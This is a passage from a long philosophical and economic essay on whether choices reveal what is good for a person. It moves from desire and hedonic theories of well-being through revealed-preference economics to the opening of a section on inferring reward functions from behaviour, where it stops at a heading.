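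Heathwood concedes that Lois might still call the prospect of being eaten "unappealing", so even the words for attraction are ambiguous. He needs to distinguish being calmly disposed to choose against something from being emotionally averse to it. He does not strictly define either, so he relies on readers to recognise the difference in themselves. Most people probably can, but someone studying another person's behaviour has no such access to that person's feelings.

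The theory might also exclude too much. Heathwood considers a perfectly cool, rational being that finds nothing appealing but plays chess and aims to win. Many people would say things go better for it when it wins. He suspects they are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things and even cries. The being he means would try to win as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did, without minding if it lost. He allows that winning might be good for such a being in the way sunshine is good for a plant, but he does not think this kind of good matters morally. An objectivist could add that excellence at chess is good for the being anyway, and Heathwood's argument about desire does not depend on denying that.

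### The case for tying preference to choice

Some philosophers of well-being have defended the behavioural sense or assumed that desire theorists must use it. Harriet Baber, in her version of the desire theory, holds that preference is "inextricably linked to choice". Richard Kraut, a critic of desire theories, discusses a man who deliberately punishes himself. The man does not want to be punished in any ordinary sense, but Kraut thinks desire theorists cannot say so, because he takes them to hold that "what we voluntarily seek is what we desire". Economists who equate preference with choice use "preference" in a similar way.

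Kraut's reading describes some desire theories accurately, but Heathwood's theory shows that a desire theorist need not accept it. Baber also rejects its simplest version, because she denies that the choices people make out of a feeling of moral obligation show what they prefer. She admits that it may be hard to tell moral motives from others. To apply her view to the man with the pizza, an observer would have to know why he gave away the slice. So even on an account that links preference to choice, a record of choices may not be enough to identify what a person prefers.

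The main attraction of the behavioural sense is that researchers can measure it, since choices are observable and feelings of appeal are not. Heathwood replies that a theory is no more likely to be true because it makes welfare easy to measure. Weight is easier to measure than health, but nobody concludes that health consists in having a certain weight. Governments and companies may still have good practical reasons to rely on choices as evidence of welfare when they have nothing better.

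The behavioural sense also fits badly with the best-known argument for subjectivism. On Railton's view, a person's good must engage that person. Nothing about a radio engages the man who turns radios on, so a theorist who counts his disposition to turn them on as the relevant attitude cannot use Railton's idea to explain why attitudes matter.

### Attraction, aversion and pleasure

Even among feelings, more than one attitude may be relevant. Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, questions the common assumption that the stronger a desire is, the better it is to fulfil it and the worse it is to have it frustrated. He wants very much not to be covered in ants. Having a bucket of ants spilled on him on his way to work would be very bad for him. But when he walks to work without any ants, he does not seem much better off than someone who has no feelings about ants.

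Suppose that fulfilling one desire would raise a person's well-being by 5 and frustrating it would lower it by 1, while fulfilling another would raise it by 1 and frustrating it would lower it by 5. A stronger desire should do more good when fulfilled and more harm when frustrated, but here the first desire does more good and the second does more harm, so no single measure of strength fits both. Pallies concludes that a desire can combine attraction, which makes it good to get something, with aversion, which makes it bad to get something. This gives a second explanation of Lois's day at the museum, because on this view avoiding what one is averse to is not a benefit in itself.

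Choices do not easily separate attraction from aversion. Pallies imagines a spirit that offers clear skies for a fee. A person would be willing to pay more if they delighted in the thought of sunshine, but also if they dreaded clouds. Because the price reflects both attitudes together, two people could offer the same amount when one stands mostly to gain and the other mostly to avoid a loss.

In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, the same philosopher argues that the two attitudes are dispositions to take pleasure and displeasure in things. He describes three violinists who play at a party. One is new to performing and expects the guests to ignore her, but would be thrilled if they listened. Another takes attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. The third only wants to be paid. All three are too absorbed in playing to notice whether anyone is listening, and they never find out. If the guests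 listened, this was very good for the newcomer and made little difference to the other two. If the guests didn't listen, this was very bad for the second violinist alone. The first two violinists both preferred to have an audience, so their preferences don't capture this difference between them.

Taking pleasure in something is more specific than getting pleasure from it. If solar flares caused a person to feel pleasure, that alone would not mean the person took pleasure in solar flares. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* defines taking pleasure in something as having a pleasant experience that represents it. This definition helps explain what it is to care about something, which other subjectivists often explain by listing examples.

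A rival view is that thinking well of something is enough to make it good for a person. The paper's counterexample is Eva, whose parents always told her that it was better to walk to work through the park than through the city. As an adult, she believes that the park is better for her and values her walks there, but she has never taken any pleasure in them. If these opinions slowly faded until she forgot she had held them, it seems she would not lose anything. This counts against theories that identify the relevant attitude with a belief about what is good for oneself, though a defender could object that someone so unmoved does not really value her walks.

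The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes a brain system for "wanting", which drives the pursuit of rewards, from one for "liking", which is associated with enjoying them. In experiments, a subject can keep pursuing a reward without appreciating it once it arrives, so pursuit is not always evidence of pleasure. Berridge does not identify this "wanting" with desire in the ordinary sense. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* uses it to adapt Parfit's example. An addict gets a craving at regular intervals and relieves it by pressing a button on his wrist that releases the drug. He takes no pleasure in the drug or in the thought of it. He seems no better off than someone with neither the cravings nor the button.

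David Chalmers's imagined "philosophical Vulcans" pose a problem for this theory. They are conscious but never feel pleasure or displeasure. They want to advance science and help those around them, and Chalmers thinks these goals matter to them. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* replies that their behaviour cannot show this, since an unconscious being could behave the same way. It adds that nobody has explained what caring without pleasure or displeasure would feel like. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't prove that such caring is impossible. People who find it obvious that a joyless life of serious purpose could go well may reasonably keep looking for an answer.

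### Values, and desires that a person can explain

Other subjectivists think liking and wanting are too shallow. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) describes the values-based theory, which holds that people benefit when they knowingly realise their values through what they do. To value something, a person must have a stable favourable attitude toward it for its own sake and identify with that attitude. For example, Ruth values music if she has loved it for years, sees this love as part of who she is and wants to be, and treats it as a good reason to practise. She must also know what music is really like.

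This theory excludes compulsions, such as repeatedly washing one's hands, and wishes that a person does nothing about, such as Ruth's wish for her former pupil to do well. Raibley mentions a further advantage, that the theory offers fewer shortcuts to well-being. People can get more of what they want simply by coming to want things that are easy to get, but it is harder to change what they really care about.

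A theory built on considered values may neglect small, unreflective pleasures. Ruth might enjoy the smell of toast every morning without regarding it as part of who she is, and it would be strange if she didn't benefit from it at all. Raibley acknowledges that such a theory may pay too little attention to ordinary desires and to processes outside a person's awareness. He responds by treating values as just one part of human agency, alongside drives and emotional responses that people do not choose.

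A more modest test is whether people can explain what they see in the things they want. Bruckner (2016) proposes this test in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* for strange desires such as the grass counter's, or the desire for a saucer of mud in Elizabeth Anscombe's example. On his view, getting what one wants contributes to well-being if and only if one could, when asked, describe the thing in a way that lets others understand its appeal. Someone who wants to watch the sunset passes if she can say that the colours are gorgeous, but fails if she can say only that she was brought up to do it and it has become a habit. The grass counter may pass too, since others need to understand what he sees in counting but need not share his taste.

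Eden Lin has replied that being attracted to the thing should be enough. He argues that the ability to describe its appeal does not help explain why getting it benefits someone, especially as the two accounts agree about every case. Defenders of Bruckner's account answer that the accounts agree because the ability to characterise what one wants is part of having a desire. Lin's point seems stronger as a claim about grounding. A small child may adore a blanket without being able to explain why, but the blanket still seems good for the child. In adults, a good description provides excellent evidence of attraction that their choices alone do not.

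### Wanting under ideal conditions

Most of the attitudes discussed so far are ones that people actually have, but many subjectivists look instead to the attitudes people would have if they were better informed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two examples of why. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy, so what she wants seems to be bad for her. And someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, although he would love it and it would be good for him.

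Richard Brandt's version counts only the desires that would survive critical reflection in light of relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Railton imagined a fully informed version of the person, free of mistakes in reasoning, and asked what this version "would want himself to want" in the person's actual situation. This extra step matters because a fully informed Ruth would already know who the murderer was and might not want to watch the crime series, but she could still want the actual Ruth to enjoy finding out. Bruckner points out that although philosophers often quote this as a theory of well-being, Railton said in a footnote that it was not the same notion as a person's welfare.

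Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get, are harder for these theories to correct than false beliefs. Suppose that the pain in Ruth's hands lasts for years and she gradually stops wanting to play the piano. More information might not bring the desire back, because she remembers well what playing was like. An idealising theorist who thinks that something has gone wrong would have to add a condition on how her preferences formed, or ask what she would want if her hands did not hurt. But the theorist should not discount every adapted preference, since people who lose one pursuit and come to love another often seem better off for having adapted.

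Ruth's behaviour would not show whether she had adapted or still longed to play. On an attraction theory, she is missing something she wants only if she still longs to play.

Some people with strange desires, like the grass counter, may not be making any mistake that information would correct. Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* gives Kraut's example of a man who hires workers and a fleet of trucks to knock down icicles. It also reports the suspicion that idealising theories rely on a hidden assumption that some things are more worth wanting than others.

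### Why a subjectivist should idealise

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" turned this suspicion into a general objection. As Sobel reports it, Enoch compares improving people's desires with improving a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its batteries because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and there would be no such reason to improve it. Similarly, correcting someone's desires makes sense if they are supposed to track a good that is independent of them. If desires ground what is good for a person, it is unclear why anyone should correct them.

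Subjectivists could say that idealised desires give more plausible verdicts. Enoch answers that many different theories could do that, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Subjectivists could also point out that people trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that people believe, rightly or wrongly, in an independent order of values that information helps them discover. He allows that his objection does not defeat subjectivists who want to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel considers this a large concession, because Brandt, Railton and other prominent defenders of idealisation meant to revise it.

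Sobel's own reply compares full information to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions help him respond to what each flavour is like for him, rather than to the toothpaste he used beforehand. The tester can take them without any idea of which flavour ought to win. Likewise, information gives people an accurate understanding of their options, so that their preferences are about those options and not about something they have imagined. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory to produce convenient answers would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is difficult to know what a fully informed person would want.

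Enoch could object that the ice-cream test, like the watch, tracks an existing fact. A subjectivist can accept this, because the fact is which flavour the person likes when he tastes it properly, and liking is an attitude. The reply works best for conditions that supply information about what an option is like, and less well for those that would change a person's character or remove desires because of their history. Enoch continued the debate in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dorsey has argued that the heart of subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

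In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that desire theorists don't need idealisation. On the simple theory he defends, each desire adds its intensity to a person's well-being if fulfilled and subtracts it if frustrated, and the value of a life is the total. For example, a thirsty man may want to drink from a river he doesn't know is polluted. With invented numbers, quenching his thirst might add 10, but the resulting illness might frustrate other desires with a combined intensity of 60, for a total of −50. If he doesn't drink, he loses only 10. The theory therefore implies that drinking is much worse for him overall, although it counts only his actual desires.

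The theory does imply that quenching his thirst is good in itself. To defend this, Heathwood compares the two lives only up to the moment before the man falls ill. Up to that point, the man who drank has had everything the other had, plus relief from his thirst. The same reasoning applies to someone who avoids the dentist although he knows he should go. If he were going to die right after the appointment whether or not he went, he would be better off spending his last minutes on something he wanted to do.

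For desires aroused by advertising, Heathwood relies on a requirement that a person must still want a thing when he gets it. Someone who stays up late watching infomercials may long for a vacuum device that cuts hair but lose interest as soon as it arrives, in which case getting it does not benefit him. If he is glad to have it and remains pleased with it, Heathwood accepts that it benefits him, since a desire is not defective merely because it arose through a process that others find objectionable.

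This approach can also explain Sobel's two examples. The woman's marriage would frustrate many of her later desires. The man who tries pineapple would come to want the taste while he was having it, and would get what he wanted. Heathwood's point about advertising would presumably extend to adaptive preferences, so if Ruth has really come to love her evenings without the piano, they are good for her. Heathwood could still say that her life would have gone better if her hands had not hurt and she had gone on playing, provided she would then have fulfilled more desires, or stronger ones.

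The defence of actual desires therefore works in most of the cases that motivate idealisation, but it does not make a person's present choices a reliable guide to what is best for them. The thirsty man's choice to drink does not show what he will want when he is ill. An idealising theorist needs to know instead what he would want now if he knew the water was polluted. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour face a related problem when they have to assume which of a person's choices are mistakes.

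### How much choices could show

Most philosophers seem to assume that finding something appealing involves at least some motivation to get it. Heathwood is not sure, and mentions Galen Strawson's thought experiment about "weather watchers", beings who cannot act but have hopes about the weather. No record of choices could show what those beings want. For people, how much choices could show depends on which attitude grounds what is good for them.

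| Attitude | How closely it is tied to choice | What choices could show about it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural desire | By definition, people most want what they freely choose | The order in which a person ranks the options, if the observer knows what the person believed about them |
| Attraction desire | Appeal usually motivates people, but duty, habit or prudence can lead them to choose something else | That something moved the person to act, but not whether or how much it appealed |
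| Attraction and aversion, counted separately | Both can lead to the same choice | At most their combined strength |
| Disposition to take pleasure in something | People often choose what they enjoy, but cravings can persist without enjoyment | Repeated choices suggest enjoyment, though compulsion and habit can produce the same record |
| Valuing | Values guide deliberation, but single choices may come from urges or tiredness | Long patterns and costly choices suggest what a person cares about, but not whether the person identifies with it |
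| Desire that the person could explain | The person may choose the same thing with or without being able to explain its appeal | Very little about the explanation, unless someone asks |
| Idealised attitude | Loosely, since people choose with the beliefs and options they have | What a person wanted in those circumstances; anything further requires assumptions about how better conditions would change it |

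## Revealed preference: choice as the definition of preference or as evidence of it

Economists developed revealed-preference theory partly to avoid making claims about states of mind. In the 1930s they explained what people bought by assuming that shoppers maximise utility, which nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to derive the theory of demand from purchases alone. His central assumption, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, was that a shopper's purchases are consistent with one another.

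### The weak axiom

If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, she reveals a preference for A over B. The weak axiom requires that she never also reveal a preference for B over A, so whenever she buys B, A must cost more than she is spending. Write p·B for the cost of B at prices p. If she buys A at prices p, where p·B ≤ p·A, and buys B at prices q, then the axiom requires that q·A > q·B.

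Suppose a roll costs 1 and a pot of jam costs 2. A shopper buys four rolls and one pot, although two rolls and two pots would have cost the same. A week later jam costs 3, and she buys two rolls and two pots, although four rolls and one pot would have been cheaper.

| Price of a roll and of a pot of jam | Cost of four rolls and one pot | Cost of two rolls and two pots | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
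| 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | Four rolls and one pot |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 8 | Two rolls and two pots |

Each week she could have afforded the bundle she bought in the other week, so her purchases violate the axiom. Indifference between the two bundles doesn't explain this. If she had liked them equally and always preferred more to less, then when jam cost 3 she would have bought five rolls and one pot for the 8 she spent. No fixed ranking of bundles fits both purchases. Perhaps a guest who loves jam was coming, or perhaps she misread a price, but her purchases alone don't show which.

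The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time. When there are three or more goods, a shopper can satisfy it and still reveal circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that excludes circles of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of purchases passes a similar test, which allows for ties, an economist can give every bundle a number so that each purchase had the highest number the shopper could afford. These numbers are a utility function. Stanley Wong later objected that Samuelson had changed his aims, since he introduced revealed preference as an alternative to utility theory but welcomed the proof that the two were equivalent.

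### What a consistent ranking shows

When a person's choices pass these tests, an economist can represent them as a ranking and use it to predict what the person will choose next. Utility numbers add no information to the ranking, because any other numbers in the same order would fit the choices equally well.

A person's choices can satisfy the axiom even if the ranking they imply doesn't exist in the person's mind. Suppose a diner always orders whichever dish comes first in the alphabet. His choices satisfy the axiom, and an economist could construct a utility function that ranks asparagus above bream and bream above cod. But the diner might not like asparagus, and might never have compared it with cod.

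Inferring welfare, the economists' usual word for well-being, from a preference ranking also needs a separate argument. Daniel Hausman points out that someone who consistently sought his own pain and suffering could satisfy the standard axioms as easily as someone who pursued his own interests. Some economists avoid this problem because, as Fumagalli notes, they use "welfare" merely as a technical term for a person's position in their own preference ranking. In that sense, the pain-seeker's welfare rises when he gets the pain he seeks, and the word no longer refers to what is good for him.

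### Politeness and commitment

Amartya Sen argued over several decades that choices do not reveal preferences by themselves. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), he describes a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but taking the last apple would be rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. She therefore rejects the apple in one case and chooses it in the other, though taking nothing was possible both times. The weak axiom forbids this pattern, yet she is behaving sensibly. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's aims or the manners she observes.

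An economist could reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options. Described this way, the guest's choices no longer conflict. But if economists may redescribe the options whenever choices conflict, no choices could violate the axiom. To decide which redescriptions are legitimate, they need to know what matters to the guest, which is what they hoped to learn from her choices.

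Sen's other objection applies even to perfectly consistent choices. In 1977 he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If other people's suffering makes someone miserable, she may help them out of sympathy and feel better for it. Someone who acts from commitment helps because she thinks it is right, although she expects to be worse off. An observer might record the same act in both cases. The man who gives away the last slice of pizza because he thinks he should is acting from commitment, and a lifetime of such choices could satisfy every axiom without showing what was best for him.

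The act of choosing can also matter in itself. In a 1997 article, Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but will not rush to take it himself. He chooses an ordinary chair because he would rather not grab the best one, so his choice does not show that he would rather not sit in it.

Hausman responds to such cases by separating preference from self-interest. He argues that economists should understand preferences as total comparative evaluations, meaning rankings that take into account everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including moral duties and manners. On this view, the dinner guest prefers, all things considered, to leave the last apple. This keeps preference closely tied to choice but weakens its link to welfare. In one of Hausman's examples, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win back the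 Senate, although she is rightly convinced that the result will not affect her interests.

### Choice together with belief

Hausman's main argument against defining preference as choice is that people choose between options as they believe them to be. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. An observer who knew only where they ate and that both restaurants were open would conclude that both men prefer Bella Napoli, and would be wrong about Tony.

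The observer can correct the inference by finding out what Tony believes. But working out his beliefs from his behaviour requires assumptions about his preferences. If we know that Tony prefers Vesuvio, his dinner at Bella Napoli suggests that he thought Vesuvio was closed. If we know instead that he thought Vesuvio was open, the same dinner suggests that he prefers Bella Napoli. Ruth's log doesn't record her beliefs either. If she starts an episode because she wrongly thinks her sister is away, the log shows that she chose television, even though she would rather have phoned her sister.

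People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses only how to vote, but a preference about who governs usually explains her choice. In a game, a player's best move may depend on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can select. If preferring one thing to another were the same as choosing it, she would have no preferences among those outcomes, and game theorists could not assign her the utilities they need.

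A defender of revealed preference can appeal to hypothetical choices instead. Hausman may never have had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, but there could still be a fact about which he would pick. Hausman replies that this is a prediction about what he would do if he believed he had those two options. The prediction requires that he already have a disposition to choose that depends on belief, and he counts such a disposition as a mental preference. Guala describes preferences more neutrally, as belief-dependent dispositions that can have different causes in different choosers, including committees, animals and robots. Hausman accepts that this account is more general and limits his own to human preferences.

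### Whether preferences are states of mind

Behaviourists about preference hold that economists who ascribe a preference are describing a pattern of actual or possible choices, while mentalists hold that they are describing a state of mind that helps to explain those choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended mentalism in 2016 with a comparison to physics. Physicists can't see electrons directly but believe in them because their best theories refer to them, and they don't confuse an electron with the detector reading that is evidence of it. Dietrich and List argue that choices may similarly be economists' main evidence about preferences without being the preferences themselves. Mentalists can therefore also use other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons.

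Johanna Thoma defends the behavioural reading in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020). She accepts that economists must take some account of beliefs, but only when describing the options. Tony thought that Vesuvio was closed, so an economist should not model eating there as one of his options, and his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants. This answers the objection from false belief. Hausman complains that, on her account, Tony and Vincent made different choices when they went to the same restaurant, and an observer cannot see the difference. Thoma calls her concession a "limited mentalism" and thinks that it leaves the main reasons for revealed-preference theory intact.

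One of those reasons concerns how finely economists have to describe options. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To get a stable ranking, an economist has to distinguish coffee on an ordinary day from coffee before a meeting, and may need many more distinctions like this. Our everyday preferences are for things like coffee, not for complete descriptions of a morning. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, opposes the common philosophical view that decision theory should explain choices by everyday mental states. Hausman answers that stable preferences are an idealisation on either reading, since an observer who had studied her choices for months would still be surprised when she drank tea for a sore throat.

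In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends that economists start with the preferences that best capture a person's choices and then ask which mental states explain the pattern. She expects these states will usually be partial evaluations of particular features, such as the taste of coffee, rather than total rankings of all the options.

The dispute matters for well-being because it changes what a preference-satisfaction theory claims. If a preference is a pattern of choices, the theory implies that things are good for Ruth because she picks them or would pick them. As described earlier, though, her picks could be the same whether or not she loved the series. Thoma is not committed to this implication, since she defends a way of modelling choices, not a theory of welfare. If a preference is a state of mind, satisfying it could be what benefits Ruth, and her choices would be evidence of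 the preference. But the total evaluations Hausman describes include duty and politeness, so they are not obviously the attitudes a subjectivist needs. The partial evaluations Thoma expects to find behind the pattern of choices, such as an attraction to the taste of coffee, look more promising.

### Preferences as indicators of welfare

Hausman and Michael McPherson defend the evidential view, on which people's preferences indicate what is good for them when they aim at their own benefit and judge it well. If Ruth wants only a good night's sleep and knows how her back feels after an hour on each of six mattresses, her choice is good evidence of which is best for her. What she watches when she is exhausted is weaker evidence of what is good for her, because she may be judging badly, and her donations to famine relief provide hardly any, because she gives to benefit others.

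Hausman and McPherson deny that any further conditions on preferences would make them the ground of what is good for a person rather than evidence of it. Their view is easiest to understand when a preference is a judgment about one's own interests. If Ruth prefers a mattress because she judges that it will be better for her, whether she is right depends on how well she sleeps on it. Better information would make her more likely to be right, but whether she is right would still depend on how well she sleeps.

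Fumagalli defends a version of the opposing view, that welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences. These are preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgment, and they need not be perfectly informed or entirely consistent. His main criticism of the evidential view is that it is hard to know whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without a theory of what welfare is. He adds that the view applies to few choices, and Hausman himself concedes that people often do not meet all of its conditions.

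Hausman replies that we can know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare without having a complete theory of it. Fumagalli answers that such generalities do not help in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree. He is right about those cases, but the disagreement may not matter much for everyday choices such as which mattress to buy. Early thermometer makers could check their instruments against melting ice and boiling water long before anyone had a correct theory of heat, and preferences might likewise be checked against clear cases of benefit and harm. Such checks would not resolve disputes like the one over the grass counter, in which the theories disagree about whether there is any benefit at all.

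Fumagalli's positive case is less convincing as an argument about what constitutes welfare. He argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. For instance, someone with circular preferences may pay a little to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, ending with A again and less money. But if we can recognise such payoffs without consulting informed preferences, Fumagalli has shown only that informed preferences track welfare, which Hausman and McPherson can accept. If the payoffs just are the satisfaction of informed preferences, he assumes his conclusion.

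Fumagalli also thinks that welfare economists can choose between behaviourist and mentalist conceptions of preference to suit their purposes. This is reasonable advice about building models, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim about what grounds a person's good. An economist's reasons for preferring one model do not seem to affect whether Ruth benefits from picking something or from having a certain attitude toward it. Fumagalli could answer that any adequate version of his theory will use one conception consistently, but he would then need to argue for that conception.

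### Defining welfare by choice

People's choices often conflict in ways that the weak axiom forbids. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to extend choice-based welfare economics to such people. They reject the usual justification for respecting choices, that they reveal a person's true objectives. On their approach, choices provide guidance "because they are choices", and economists need no account of what lies behind them.

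Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a set of options together with an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner should not count when evaluating the result, such as the order of the options on a page or which one is the default. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary condition. Suppose that when Ruth can either play the piano or watch a television series, she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, but she never watches the news when she could play the piano. The criterion ranks the piano above the news and leaves the piano and the series unranked.

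The resulting comparisons cannot form a circle. Bernheim and Rangel assume that for every finite set of options there is some relevant situation in which the person faces exactly that set and chooses something from it. Suppose that someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Faced with A, B and C together, this person could not choose B, because A is available, or C, because B is available, or A, because C is available. This contradicts the assumption that the person chooses something.

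A criterion that never overrules a choice leaves many comparisons open. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. When students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, they valued the mug at a median of $3.12. When the experimenters first gave students the mug and then asked at what prices they would sell it, the median was $7.12. Different students took part in each version, but a person who behaved in both ways would take $5 over the mug when choosing, yet refuse to sell the mug for $5. If the wording is an ancillary condition, the criterion does not determine whether the mug or the $5 is better for her, although it does rank $8 above the mug and the mug above $3. Fumagalli regards such bounds as useful information about preferences, even without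 an exact value.

Economists can narrow the gap by excluding some choices as irrelevant to welfare, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. But choices alone do not show which ones to exclude. Someone might plan on Monday to save money on Friday, but then spend it when Friday comes. One economist might discard Friday's choice on the grounds that the person gave in to temptation, while another might discard Monday's on the grounds that people appreciate rewards properly only when they are close. Bernheim later proposed excluding a choice if the person's understanding of the options conflicted with the available information and they would have chosen differently had they understood correctly. According to Fumagalli, Thoma thinks that economists who make such exceptions have already abandoned the preference-based approach.

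The criterion works least well when the act of choosing affects what people choose. If Sen's guest never picks the comfortable chair for himself, the criterion ranks the ordinary chair above it. A host who followed this ranking would seat the guest in the ordinary chair, though the guest would be delighted with the comfortable one. If the guest would take the comfortable chair when nobody was looking, his choices conflict and the criterion doesn't rank the chairs. The host could do better by knowing what the guest likes. The man in Quinn's example, who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, unambiguously chooses to turn them on, so the criterion ranks turning them on above leaving them off.

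The radios are not a problem for Bernheim and Rangel if "welfare" means only what their definition makes it mean. Bernheim describes their framework as defining welfare directly by choice instead of understanding it as well-being. He finds the well-being approach intuitively appealing but thinks it faces conceptual difficulties. A government may have good reasons to use a choice-based standard, since it limits how far officials can replace people's choices with their own opinions. These reasons concern how officials should decide, so they do not show that choosing something makes it good for the person who chooses it.

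### Removing mistakes to find "true" preferences

Many behavioural economists take another approach, which Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, compare people's decisions with those they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their proposed "nudges", such as displaying fruit prominently in a cafeteria, are meant to make people better off by their own standards.

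In some cases it is clear what the mistake is. Infante and colleagues mention households that overpay for energy because the tariffs are confusing. Since the energy is the same, we can safely assume they would rather pay less. But most of the choices that interest behavioural economists have no such independent standard. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The hour at which people choose seems a poor reason for eating an unhealthy snack next week, but this does not show whether the mistake was choosing the unhealthy snack or the healthy one.

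More formal consistency conditions also fail to determine which of two conflicting preferences to give up. In a version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let u be the utility of $500,000, v the utility of $2,500,000, and 0 the utility of nothing. Under expected utility theory, the first preference implies u > 0.1v + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.1v, and the second implies 0.1v > 0.11u. No values of u and v satisfy both inequalities, so the theory rules out holding both preferences.

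Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on an implicit model of a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Behavioural economists do not believe this literally, but they assume that people have a capacity to form the same preferences in every context once errors are removed. Infante and colleagues see no general reason to expect such a capacity. People buy more of what is displayed prominently, and psychologists can explain this by how attention affects the weight people give to each feature. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to that explanation. Nor have economists described the correct reasoning that would turn a hungry worker's competing considerations into a single ranking.

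Hausman replied with the case of Joe, who buys cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently and fruit when it doesn't. Hausman argues that if Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he really prefers fruit, without imagining an agent inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that life should have some room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. If we asked him which of these attitudes reflects his real preference, his answer might also depend on where he was when we asked.

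Fumagalli replies that his theory requires preferences to meet certain conditions but does not require an inner agent. Economists can often reconstruct a ranking from the choices that are consistent with one another, and can use eye-tracking or factual questions to check whether people noticed and understood their options. In experiments, people who see that their choices are intransitive are often willing to revise them. This evidence makes purification more credible when people misunderstand their options or make slips, but it helps less with Joe, who understands cake and fruit and whose problem is how to weigh them.

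If Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, a theory that grounds his good in his error-free preferences implies that neither is better for him, or that which is better depends on the context. A theory based on attitudes he actually has, such as his enjoyment of the cake or his later dismay when he looks in the mirror, can still explain how each option affects him. The same problem arises for the company whose model of Ruth's evenings allows for her tiredness and ranks the piano first. If there is a fact about what Ruth would choose when rested, the company can be right or wrong about it. But that fact settles what is better for her only if her rested choices have more authority than her tired ones, and the company cannot learn from her log whether they do.

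## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, and what behaviour leaves undetermined

A company can't tell from Ruth's evenings whether she would rather watch the crime series or play the piano without assuming something about how tiredness affects her choices. AI researchers write such assumptions as equations, which has allowed them to prove what behaviour alone can show about a person's preferences.

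### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model a person's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The person's behaviour is a policy π that gives the probability of each action in each state.

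Suppose that on any evening Ruth is either in practice at the piano or out of practice. She can watch television, play scales or play a piece. Playing scales leaves her in practice the next evening, while watching television or playing a piece leaves her out of practice. Television earns a reward of 3, scales earn 0, and a piece earns 10 if she is in practice and 1 if she isn't. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

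The value of an action includes what it makes possible later:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and the sum is over all possible next states. If Ruth alternates scales and pieces, V(out) = 0.9 × V(in) and V(in) = 10 + 0.9 × V(out), so V(out) is about 47.4 and V(in) about 52.6. When she is out of practice, an evening of television followed by the best choices afterwards is worth only 45.6. So the best policy is to play scales one evening and a piece the next, although the scales earn nothing.

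That calculation runs from rewards to a policy, and IRL runs in the opposite direction.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

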